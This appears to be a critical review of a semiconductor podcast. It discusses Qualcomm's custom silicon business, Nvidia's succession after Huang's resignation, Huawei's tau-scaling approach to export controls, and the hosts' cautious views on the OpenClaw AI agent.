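Strong demand for XPUs doesn't determine which suppliers will profit. Lyons reported that Qualcomm had two programmes shipping for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and that they made up most of its $5 billion data centre target. Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* reports that Qualcomm's earlier guidance was more cautious, at least $1 billion from two such customers in fiscal 2027. The two figures are compatible because the guidance was only a minimum.

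Qualcomm also owns Alphawave, whose circuits move data between chips at high speed. Lyons thought Intel lacked some of the designs it needed and asked whether it should buy "its own Alphawave". Intel's custom business was growing fast, he wrote, but wasn't yet making XPUs. He also asked whether AMD, which sells its Instinct accelerators to many customers, should enter the custom chip business. A custom chip could bring AMD a large buyer, but it could also replace Instinct sales to that buyer.

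### Nvidia after Huang

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Lyons and Sekar recorded an episode two hours after the news and argued that Nvidia had no succession plan. They saw Ian Buck as the only plausible internal candidate, partly because Huang had dominated the company's public appearances and left other executives little known.

The hosts thought Huang's way of running Nvidia would be even harder to replace than Huang. About 60 people reported directly to him, and they doubted that any successor could manage so many. The natural response would be to add layers of management, which they feared would bring the bureaucracy that had held back Intel. Among outside candidates, they considered Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, credible because he had worked at Nvidia and already led a chip company. They expected Lisa Su to stay at AMD and attack a weakened Nvidia.

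The argument about Huang's 60 reports is stronger than the one about the missing plan. Boards rarely publish their succession plans, and a low public profile is weak evidence of how well an executive is prepared. Listeners may also want to know that Lyons had been a guest on Arm's podcast, though the case for Haas is based on Haas's career.

### Export controls and AI agents

Lyons's work deals with government policy most directly when it covers the US restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. These machines print the finest features on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes them, and the hosts put their price at about $400 million each. In May the Chinese company Huawei announced a method that it said would match the most advanced future chips without EUV. Commentators declared that ASML was finished and the export controls were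 useless.

Huawei calls its method tau scaling, after the Greek letter engineers use for delay. The method tries to make signals arrive sooner across the whole system instead of shrinking transistors. One technique is to bond two layers of logic circuits face to face, which shortens the wires between them and doubles the number of transistors in the same area. On 29 May Sekar and Lyons called this sensible engineering by a company with limited options. Each product needs two wafers from older machines, so Huawei would need more lithography. Manufacturers with EUV can also stack their own, more advanced wafers, and the hosts expected China to fall further behind once those manufacturers did so.

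Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, was similarly unimpressed and wrote that "there's little new here". Stacking also lowers yield. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work and a manufacturer bonds whole wafers without sorting them first, only 64% of the pairs will work.

The hosts' reasoning is good evidence that the controls aren't useless, because it shows that they raise China's costs. It is weaker evidence of how well the controls will work. China might accept expensive chips if it can make enough of them, even while other countries stay ahead. The hosts also pointed out that the US doesn't restrict bonding equipment the way it restricts EUV.

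In February the hosts discussed the practical risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf. They worried about giving such software passwords and personal data, advised against running it on a personal laptop, and expected people to keep overseeing automated work. By March, Sekar had set up OpenClaw on a home server. In November, Lyons wrote on Chipstrat about the business side of agents, asking who would pay for their inference and what they would mean for companies from Google to Anthropic.
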